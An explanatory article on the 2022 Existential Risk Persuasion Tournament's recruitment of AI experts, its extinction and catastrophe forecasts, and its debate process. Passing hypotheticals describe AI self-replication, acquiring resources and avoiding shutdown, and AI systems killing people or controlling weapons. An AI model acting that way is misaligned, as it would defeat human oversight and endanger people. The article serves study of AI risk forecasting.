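# How the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament chose its AI experts and collected their forecasts

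## What the tournament was for and what it asked about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely it was that artificial intelligence, nuclear war and other dangers would kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Eighty of them were experts whom the organisers had selected for their knowledge of a particular danger or of long-run risks in general, and 32 of these experts specialised in AI. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly in geopolitics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, published the results in July 2023. The Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund provided the funding. The latter makes grants within effective altruism,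 a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good.

The design goes back to March 2022, when *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed a new kind of tournament for forecasting risks that might end the human species. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and became FRI's research director. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who has spent much of his career measuring the accuracy of political forecasts. That spring, Tetlock's team sought participants through a notice that used an earlier name for the event, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. In the notice, Tetlock wrote that the aim was to learn "how much predictive value we can extract from human judgment" on matters that some sceptics regard as impossible to forecast.

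Karger later gave a more practical reason in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People at congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, he said, but hardly anyone states the probability they start from. In economics, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly collected expectations of growth, unemployment and inflation since the 1960s, so anyone can see how opinion has changed. Karger wanted a similar reference point for existential risk, though he acknowledged that the experts and the superforecasters might both turn out to be wrong.

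The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also wanted to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately do the same for the distant future. If so, a good short-run record would be a reason to trust someone's long-run forecasts. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes a plan to compare the same people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, so most of the comparison is still decades away.

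### Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask many people to give probabilities for the same questions. Each question is about something that will clearly have happened, or not, by a stated date. After that date, the organisers compare the forecasts with the outcome, often using the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Over a hundred or so questions, luck starts to even out and differences in skill begin to show.

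The best-known exercise of this kind before 2022 was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead through a series of tournaments funded by the US government. The project called its best performers superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that random guessing on the second-year questions would have earned a Brier score of 0.53, where lower is better. Most participants beat that score, and the superforecasters did much better than the average participant. In the interview, Karger says only that ordinary people produced forecasts "as accurate or maybe more accurate than experts in some domains".

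That record covers a narrow range. The charity Founders Pledge says in its guide to forecasting that crowd forecasts have proven useful only for well-defined, short-term problems. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one reader said that the "short time horizons" of the superforecasters' record in the XPT report referred to zero to two years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, says there is limited evidence that the superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects such as AI, long-range questions or unprecedented events. A question about human extinction from AI by 2100 involves all three.

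One reason to bring in specialists was that a superforecaster may have a good sense of how often wars break out and how slowly institutions change, but little idea whether current machine learning methods will keep improving. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treated the choice between specialists and superforecasters as an open dispute between defenders of established expertise and people who would rather trust generalists with a good record. They gave even odds that mixed teams would do better than either kind of participant alone.

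The organisers expected superforecasters to predict more accurately and specialists to be better at picking out early warning signs. They also expected specialists to raise more false alarms, especially about events that fitted their own theories, and to be slow to notice when things were going another way. The first results do not show the expected gap in accuracy. On the 38 questions with known outcomes by 2025, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical scores, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

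### A forecast that nobody can check in time

A forecasting tournament works when forecasters live to see the outcome. Few of the people who made forecasts for 2100 in the XPT will be alive that year, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The organisers therefore could not tie payments to the outcome, and the participants could not learn from their mistakes. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions about next year can be scored strictly but may have little to do with extinction.

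The delay may also change how people answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock cite earlier work by Tetlock in which forecasters, especially those who saw the world through one big idea, made bolder, more theory-driven predictions when they had to wait a long time for feedback. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found a similar pattern in the XPT, where the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They consider this consistent with people seeking to confirm their existing beliefs when they are at less risk of embarrassment. The pattern could also reflect sincere belief, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100.

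The March 2022 plan contained three answers to the problem:

- Ask short-run indicator questions alongside the long-run ones. These concern events a few years off that seem connected with the distant outcome, such as an AI system reaching a certain score on a test of software engineering.
- Ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. Organisers can check such a prediction as soon as the other answers are in, even when both concern the year 2100.
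- Reward explanations that help other people to forecast better, so that a participant gains by sharing a good argument.

Each of these is only a proxy for the truth about 2100. Somebody has to judge which indicators matter, and the authors admit that they know of no objective way to ensure a good choice. They call predicting other people's predictions a "silver-standard" measure that should be treated warily, and warn that agreement between teams may come from a shared misconception. They also address the objection that long-range accuracy soon falls to the level of chance. They reply that a tournament could still be worth running even if it improved foresight only over the next one to five years, because policymakers could adjust as they went along.

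### The two main AI questions

The tournament had 59 questions, according to an outside account in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). FRI counted 172 in its later work on accuracy, presumably because many questions had several parts or dates. Nearly all the numbers that people now quote about AI come from two of the 59.

In Question 3, on catastrophe, participants gave the probability that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people in 2022) within a five-year period. In Question 4, on extinction, FRI asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Participants gave separate answers to both questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

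These definitions let an observer tell whether the event had happened, but they leave out much of what people worry about. If AI systems took permanent control of the world's governments and economies but killed few people, that would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the XPT. The philosopher Toby Ord used a broader idea, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, when he put the risk from unaligned AI at 10% over the following century in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Writers often set his figure beside the XPT's extinction figures, although they measure different things. The XPT's definition of extinction is also harder to meet than it may look, because the threshold is 5,000 survivors and a few remote communities would be enough to exceed it.

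Besides these two questions, the tournament asked others of the same form about nuclear weapons, dangers that do not come from human activity, and catastrophe or extinction from any cause. It covered pandemic disease less than the organisers' interests would suggest. FRI's funders feared that detailed discussion of pathogens might give dangerous ideas to the wrong people, so FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament.

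Many of the remaining questions covered nearer-term indicators. Several concerned AI: scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Others covered the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%.

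### The headline figures

The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a few extreme forecasts hardly affect it.) For an AI catastrophe by the same date, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The full set below comes from the table that Hadshar published with FRI.

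| Question | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The expert medians come from about thirty people. The ratio between the two groups' figures is largest for the nearest date. The experts' figure for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for 2100. But the 2030 ratio deserves little weight because the figures are so small (the superforecasters' is one in a million). Karger says in the interview that researchers do not yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

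None of these questions told participants to assume that advanced AI would exist, so each answer combines a view on whether such systems will arrive with a view on what they would do. FRI separated the two in a survey after the tournament by asking for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction among the same respondents in the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, with just over twenty people answering. The comparison is rough because the survey question did not define extinction or name AI as its cause. Even so, doubts about timing seem to explain part of the superforecasters' low figures, though a sixfold gap remains when both groups assume that the technology arrives.

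FRI asked all participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters had given AI disasters low probabilities. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, higher than their figure for AI. They thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.074%.

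Two other XPT figures that often come up in discussions of AI are the median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, which were 6% among experts in all fields and 1% among superforecasters. The corresponding medians for catastrophe from any cause were 20% and 9%. FRI asked about total risk separately, so these figures are not sums of the answers on AI, nuclear weapons and the rest. Later in the same interview, Karger, speaking from memory, mistakenly gave 6% and 1% as the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI.

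## How the experts were recruited and who they were

The organisers looked for experts by writing to organisations working on existential risk, to university departments, and to research labs at universities and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. In spring 2022 they also posted a notice on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally", and told anyone unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway.

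Applicants had to be able to spend at least three hours a week on forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. The organisers offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000 each, depending on how much they contributed and how accurate their forecasts were. They also offered $2,000 each to ten of the people who completed the application form by 13 May, and accurate answers to certain forecasting questions in the form improved an applicant's chances.

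Someone who worked the minimum weekly hours for the minimum pay earned between $42 and $56 an hour. That is good money for a graduate student but probably not for a senior researcher at an AI company, who would need another reason to join. The organisers appealed to the importance of the subject and promised training that had improved people's forecasts in a randomised trial. They also printed recommendations from William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk. These would have meant most to readers who already took existential risk seriously.

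### Screening and the make-up of the group

Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts independently sorted them by field, based on their publications and work history. When the analysts disagreed, they discussed the case as a group and a third person settled it. The organisers then offered places to the applicants with the most expertise.

The 80 experts were 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, along with 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity. They varied widely in seniority. The XPT report mentions well-published AI researchers from leading company and university labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks.

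The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes the screening in one paragraph and a footnote, and gives no minimum number of papers or years of work. It also doesn't separate the AI experts who build AI systems from those who study the dangers of building them, although the two groups might well give different answers about extinction. When a reader asked about the biorisk experts' backgrounds, FRI replied that it couldn't give details of participants' institutions and roles because of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't check whether several of the AI experts came from the same lab or research group, which would make their answers less independent than a count of 32 suggests.

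For each question, the organisers report separate figures for domain experts, who specialise in the question's field, and non-domain experts, who specialise in another. On a question about AI, the 32 AI specialists are the domain experts, and the 33 specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and climate are the non-domain experts. On a question about nuclear war, the 12 nuclear specialists are the domain experts, and the AI specialists count as non-domain experts. The 15 generalists have their own figures. Without this separation, the AI specialists would have a large influence on the experts' median for every risk because there were so many of them. The experts' 6% figure for extinction from any cause combines all the fields, so the AI specialists do have a large influence on it, and it might have been different with fewer of them and more climate scientists.

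In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Two hundred hours a year is only about four hours a week, which is not much for a professional, but most of the experts did not reach it. Some of those who fell short may have worked full time on machine learning or climate science without regarding it as work on existential risk.

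In the same survey, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Attendance is a rough measure of involvement, since people can go to a meetup without joining the movement or share its concerns without ever going to one. Still, the organisers concluded that the sample "drew heavily" from the effective altruism community, where many people regard AI as one of the greatest dangers of the century. The percentages cover experts in all fields, so the share among the 32 AI experts could be higher or lower.

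Some anonymous participants later complained online about the screening. One wrote that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't one. Another suspected, after reading some baffling answers, that the organisers had not been strict about who qualified. These comments are weak evidence, because participants knew most of their teammates only by username and even a superforecaster can give a careless answer. Wrongly counting one or two people as superforecasters would also have little effect on the median of 88 superforecasters' answers, and would not change the AI experts' median.

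A third participant's account is more relevant to the experts. This person found the tournament through a blog and got a place despite having, by their own description, no relevant qualifications. The organisers divided all 169 participants into experts and superforecasters, so they must have counted this person as one or the other. Nobody has confirmed the account, and it does not show that the analysts misjudged any of the 32 AI experts.

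### Who answered and who dropped out

Nearly all the AI experts answered the two main questions, but fewer remained at the end. In the tables Hadshar published with FRI, 23 of the 32 AI experts (72%) answered the later survey question about extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, compared with 78 of the 89 superforecasters (88%).

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave much higher dropout rates, 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The reader did not explain what counted as dropping out, and the expert figure covers all fields. Of the 32 AI experts, 29 gave a forecast on extinction, so the 51% can't mean that half of them never did. The rates might refer to people who stopped taking part before the last stage. Hadshar's counts are safer to use, and they also show that experts were more likely than superforecasters to drop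 out.

The workload probably contributed to participants dropping out. The tournament ran for more than four months, longer than the organisers had advertised. Someone answering all 59 questions in the advertised hours would have had less than 50 minutes for each, including time to read and discuss other people's views. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and gradually losing motivation. Another found the tournament a drag at times but stayed because of the money, a sense of commitment and a wish to see more forecasting of this kind. A superforecaster who forecasts as a hobby would have had less trouble finding the time than a researcher with papers to finish.

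Dropouts may have affected the median forecasts, because the people who stayed to the end seem to have been a little less worried about AI extinction than the rest. In Hadshar's tables, the 29 AI experts who forecast AI extinction by 2100 in the tournament had a median of 3%, while the 21 of them who also answered the later survey had a median of 2%. The superforecasters' median was also lower among those who answered the survey. With so few experts, though, two or three people could account for the difference in the experts' medians.

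The main AI figures would be imprecise even if nobody had dropped out. If the 29 experts who forecast AI extinction had been a random sample from a larger population, a 95% confidence interval for that population's median would run from about the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. FRI published such intervals for its medians. According to a comment on FRI's announcement, the upper end of the interval for extinction from any cause was about three times the lower end for domain and non-domain experts, and twice the lower end for superforecasters.

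Two anonymous reviewers assessed the XPT report for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the version that Karger and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. According to that comparison, the suggestions they had not adopted included further statistical measures and inference. Such additions would give a better idea of how much the medians might vary by chance, but they wouldn't show whether the experts who applied differed from those who never saw the notice or didn't want to take part.

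### Whether selection raised the estimates

In an appendix to the XPT report, the organisers warn that they cannot claim the people who signed up were representative of experts in their fields. FRI found some of its biorisk experts through the EA Forum and organisations working on existential risk, so it expected them to be more worried about catastrophe than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. After a reader asked about this, FRI changed its write-up to say that the biorisk experts were "unlikely" to be representative of their field, rather than that they "may not" be. The organisers used the same channels to find AI experts, which is good reason to expect a similar bias among them.

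A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested another way selection could have raised the estimates. Superforecasters enjoy forecasting tournaments and often build part of their identity around them, but spending months debating existential risk with strangers is a much stranger choice for an AI researcher. The researchers who agree to it may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to accept arguments that AI could destroy humanity. On this view, the experts' higher estimates partly reflect their personality rather than their knowledge of AI.

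The reader suggested two tests. FRI could give all participants a standard personality test and check whether openness correlates with higher estimates of risk. It could also invite academics from unrelated fields, who would be as busy as the experts, to a similar tournament. If they also gave high estimates, that would suggest that willingness to join such an event matters more than knowledge of the subject. Consistent with this idea, tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that people's answers depend partly on a general outlook and partly on their views about each technology. But people may have good reasons for such an outlook. For instance, someone who thinks governments handle new dangers badly would worry about all three.

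Effective altruism can't easily explain the nuclear experts' forecasts, however. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio was about eight. If the experts had simply repeated the movement's usual views, their nuclear figure should have been low, since Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, using a broader definition than the XPT's. A simpler explanation that might cover both fields is that people tend to specialise in a danger because they already think it is serious. That would raise the experts' estimates regardless of where the organisers advertised. Long study of a danger could also give people good reasons to worry, and the tournament's figures don't distinguish between these two explanations.

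Karger argues in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that selection may have worked the other way. The most worried experts might have refused to spend 50 hours on forecasts when they could be trying to reduce the risk. This does not concern him much, because the experts' estimates were close to those in earlier surveys. But those surveys also have selection problems. Only 17% of the machine learning researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. The XPT's participants also knew about earlier estimates, because the background material for the AI questions listed seven, four of which were 5%. Agreement with past work is therefore weaker support than it would be if the experts had never seen that work.

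Karger has stronger evidence of selection among the superforecasters. He and his colleagues approached many of them personally and through the online forum where superforecasters organise their work. Three told him they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. The superforecasters who joined may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. If so, the gap between superforecasters as a whole and the XPT's AI experts would be even wider than the gap between the published medians.

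For the AI experts, the case for an upward bias is stronger than Karger's case for a downward one. It is based on where the organisers advertised and what the experts said about themselves, while Karger gives no example of an expert who was too worried to join. The size of the bias is unknown, and the later accuracy results do not help estimate it, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

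### Whom a better sample would represent

Measuring the bias would require knowing what a representative group of AI risk experts looks like, and there is no agreed list of such experts. FRI made the same point about biorisk, saying it was unclear what population one would sample from.

Choosing experts to forecast extinction from AI is difficult partly because it is unclear what they should be experts in. The forecast depends on how governments and armies would respond as well as on how AI develops, so one reader of the XPT results argued that superforecasters, with their knowledge of geopolitics, might be better placed to judge than AI researchers. Even a random sample of AI researchers would not settle which group is better placed.

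Pew Research Center had a similar problem when it surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October 2024. It collected the names of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, then asked the people who responded to confirm that their work or research related to AI. Pew could not weight the answers to match the whole population of AI experts, because no definitive figures for that population exist, and it warned that the results represented only the people who responded. Its selection rule was still clear enough that another team could produce much the same list from the same conference programmes. An outsider could not rebuild the XPT's group of AI experts this way, because membership depended on who applied and on the analysts' judgement.

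For a later project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, important technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists from a broad range of non-governmental organisations. These experts answer monthly surveys about AI, as do superforecasters and members of the public.

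## How teams discussed the questions and wrote their rationales

An AI expert who stayed to the end of the XPT had four chances to answer the question about extinction from AI, only the first of them before any contact with other participants. Each stage also called for a rationale, a written explanation of the forecast, and by the end the participants had written more than five million words.

### The four stages

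Karger explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants worked alone in the first stage. They all had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, and each also received a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions. An AI expert could read the question page, including its definitions and background material, but not anyone else's forecast.

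In the second stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts on separate teams. Each expert team mixed fields, so an AI specialist discussed extinction from AI with people who studied nuclear weapons, pathogens or the climate. Team members compared forecasts and could revise their own.

In the third stage, the organisers combined the two kinds of team, so AI experts could argue with superforecasters directly for the first time. Everyone could also revise their forecasts again. One participant recalled that people had been taking part for months by then, and that the organisers no longer required forum posts, which they had required in the second stage. In the fourth stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

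Participants answered independently only in the first stage. A biology expert later admitted to going along with everyone else's predictions on AI, having little to contribute. That would not affect the AI experts' median, but it makes the non-domain experts' AI forecasts less useful as a separate opinion.

### Inside a team

One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, remembered their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and felt no connection with any of them. The AI rationales that FRI later quoted came from nine teams. If there were no other mixed teams, each was assigned about 19 members, and the dozen may have been those who stayed active. One team wrote of "the team's AI expert", in the singular, although an even split would have given each of nine teams three or four experts.

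Team members exchanged views in written comment threads, at whatever time suited them. The same participant thought that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details and had to rely on their own notes. Other people's notes were often hasty and hard to follow. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, writes in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that finding new comments meant working through many separate pages, and that people often hid their forecasts from teammates by accident because they had done something in the wrong order.

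The organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions to focus on and encouraged them to look at more. Teams differed in how much they discussed each question. One participant said that only about a third of their team took part in discussion. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. A third participant found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

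### What a team rationale contained

Each team had to summarise its members' main arguments for both high and low forecasts. The teams wrote these summaries as wikis, pages that any member could edit, and labelled arguments as supporting a higher or a lower forecast. Toward the end, they read one another's wikis. McCluskey thought this added very little, because other teams had rarely thought of anything important that his own had missed.

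The most common argument for a low forecast of extinction from AI was that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, which is twice the threshold of 5,000 survivors. Another compared remote communities to raccoons and argued that an AI system would gain nothing by hunting them down, since they could not threaten it. Forecasters arguing for higher forecasts replied that advanced AI might develop weapons nobody has yet imagined, or kill people without trying to. In one team's example, an AI system lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal corroding.

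A second dispute was about how fast AI would progress. Forecasters with high estimates cited decades of successful AI research, with no clear sign of a slowdown, and recent systems that had surprised specialists. Those with low estimates replied that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed, and that current methods might need a fundamental breakthrough to reach it. The teams also disagreed about whether people would give AI control of dangerous systems. Some thought nobody would let AI control nuclear weapons, because its speed would bring little benefit and much risk. Others expected armed forces to do it anyway, to react faster to a suspected attack.

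These disputes are largely separate, which made them hard to settle by debate. A superforecaster could agree that AI would advance quickly and still give a tiny probability of extinction because of the remote tribes. The logistics argument is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, which may be one reason the AI experts' median was 12% for catastrophe and only 3% for extinction.

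Karger acknowledges that the published summaries depend on the judgement of the research assistants and analysts who picked out the main patterns from a very large body of text. The summaries also do not show how many people held each view or which arguments changed people's forecasts.

### Rewards for persuasion

In the March 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues proposed to measure how much an explanation helped its readers by the average fall in their squared error after reading it:

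persuasiveness = average of [(p − y)² − (q − y)²]

Here p is a reader's forecast before reading, q is the forecast afterwards, and y is the outcome, 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. Suppose a reader lowers a forecast from 0.10 to 0.05 and the event does not occur. The reader's squared error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0025, so the writer gains 0.0075. If the event does occur, the error rises from 0.81 to 0.9025 and the writer loses 0.0925, about twelve times as much. A writer who persuades many readers of something false therefore gets a bad score.

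The measure is much less useful for very small probabilities. An argument that moved a reader from the AI experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38% would score less than 0.001 if humanity survived, even though it closed the whole gap between the two groups. The formula also requires the outcome, y, which isn't available for extinction by 2100, so the organisers would have needed a substitute.

The XPT rewarded persuasion, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not say in its announcement that it used this formula. It described bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The second condition gave some protection against paying people just for eloquence. It is unclear how much the bonuses changed anyone's behaviour. McCluskey knew of "some sort of rewards" for influential comments but largely ignored them.

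### Numbers on the question page

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and the XPT's background material on AI risk contained several estimates that could serve as anchors. Besides the four estimates of 5%, it gave 10%, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. One participant, who forecast a 22% chance of extinction, suspected that others had treated 10% as the highest respectable answer and had not gone above it for fear of looking even crazier.

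The material may also have shaped participants' methods. Another participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had copied the approach of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, replacing his numbers with their own. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps. He gives 65% to advanced AI systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to use them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65% to some of them seeking power in very harmful ways. These multiply to about 13.5%, and further steps reduce the result to about 5%. The participant worried that people who cannot picture a step clearly give it something near 50%, so the method tends to produce an answer around 5% regardless of the true risk. Four steps at 50% each, for example, multiply to about 6%.

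Anchoring on the list can't by itself explain the gap between the groups, because the superforecasters had the same material and their median was only 0.38%. One reader suggested that superforecasters resist anchors better and noticed that most of the estimates came from the effective altruism movement. Many AI experts may also have already known these estimates and formed their views long before the tournament, in which case the list would have added little.

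The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found a much larger effect in a separate survey of the public. When respondents gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. When FRI asked for odds and showed different example probabilities, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Because the format and the examples changed together, it isn't clear which mattered more. One reader of FRI's announcement blamed the examples of very unlikely events, while another thought that asking for odds would be enough to make people think of lotteries and other remote chances. They discussed an experiment that would vary the examples separately from the format.

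An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not spent much time on this kind of framing when designing the tournament. The employee thought the experts were probably less affected than the public because most of them already had considered views, and that superforecasters were more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but FRI did not test it on either group. A much smaller effect would still matter. If it were a thousand times weaker among AI experts than among the public, changing the format could still turn 3% into 1 in 25,000.

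Avital Morris, who wrote with FRI about its plans for further research, explains that people usually ignore very small probabilities but exaggerate them when asked to think about them. The XPT asked about dozens of dangers and related developments, one after another. A participant who dropped out said this felt a little like a push poll, a survey designed to change opinions as much as to measure them. FRI planned to try comparisons instead, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

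### Why views barely converged

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", although FRI had expected discussion to bring the forecasts closer together. Morris writes that on the most disputed questions, including extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning.

Estimates changed little overall. According to McCluskey, AI experts and superforecasters came somewhat closer on AI risk even though the superforecasters became more sceptical, so the experts must have lowered their estimates by more. An expert who commented on his post remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, by offering considerations they had not thought of and correcting misreadings of the questions, but agreed that the overall change was small.

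McCluskey also reports one dramatic convergence, in which AI experts lowered their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the sceptics' figure. The change may reflect only a few people, since just two AI experts answered a neighbouring question about computing power, and Karger says the short-run questions had too few repeated forecasts to measure convergence. The convergence also does not mean that the experts had become more accurate. When McCluskey wrote his account in 2023, he had already seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model from the AI company Anthropic.

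McCluskey's main complaint is that the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have concentrated on the points that divided people most, such as when AI would become dangerous if its goals did not match ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He also says that discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. More time for the same kind of discussion probably would not have helped, but a narrower set of questions might have.

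The comment threads were another obstacle. One participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a written thread with long delays, and had wanted to set up calls during the tournament. About three superforecasters answered the AI extinction question for every AI expert, which McCluskey thinks put mild social pressure on the experts. This pressure could help explain why the experts lowered their forecasts, but not why the superforecasters became more sceptical.

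Another participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. This is possible, because the organisers had given experts and superforecasters time to form separate teams before mixing them. But it fits poorly with the participant who felt no connection to a dozen usernames. If loyalty played a part, it may have been to a wider community, such as the superforecasters or the effective altruism movement, rather than to a team that had existed for a few weeks.

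In the journal version of their results, Karger and colleagues look for the cause in how people reason. Someone who treats other thoughtful people's estimates as evidence should usually move at least part of the way toward them. The researchers therefore find the result puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners, but less so if they were seeking to confirm their beliefs. They give the same explanation for the extreme long-run forecasts of the participants most worried about AI. Those participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, and someone who thinks most people already share their worry has less reason to reconsider it.

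This evidence concerns the worried side, so it does less to explain why the superforecasters held firm. The two groups may also have failed to persuade each other simply because most participants had already heard the main arguments, and hearing them again gave them little reason to change their forecasts. McCluskey saw little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know.

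### A closer debate in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 that removed several of these obstacles. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks on that subject alone. They read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested them.

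The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The XPT's advertised minimum came to 36–48 hours for all 59 questions. Sceptics and concerned participants could both summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

Their forecasts still hardly converged. The median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among sceptics. Many participants did not attribute these changes to the arguments they had heard.

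The groups also looked for cruxes, events whose outcome would change people's minds, and wanted ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger says the sceptics would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Averaged over the possible outcomes, one of the strongest cruxes would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-percentage-point gap.

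The follow-up is good evidence that scattered attention and slow comment threads were not the main causes of the XPT's result, but it was not a controlled test. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and people with extreme views may be harder to persuade than an AI expert whose forecast was near the XPT median of 3%. The concerned group also spent much less time on the project than the sceptics. Karger doubts that more time would have helped, since the participants understood one another by the end and still disagreed.

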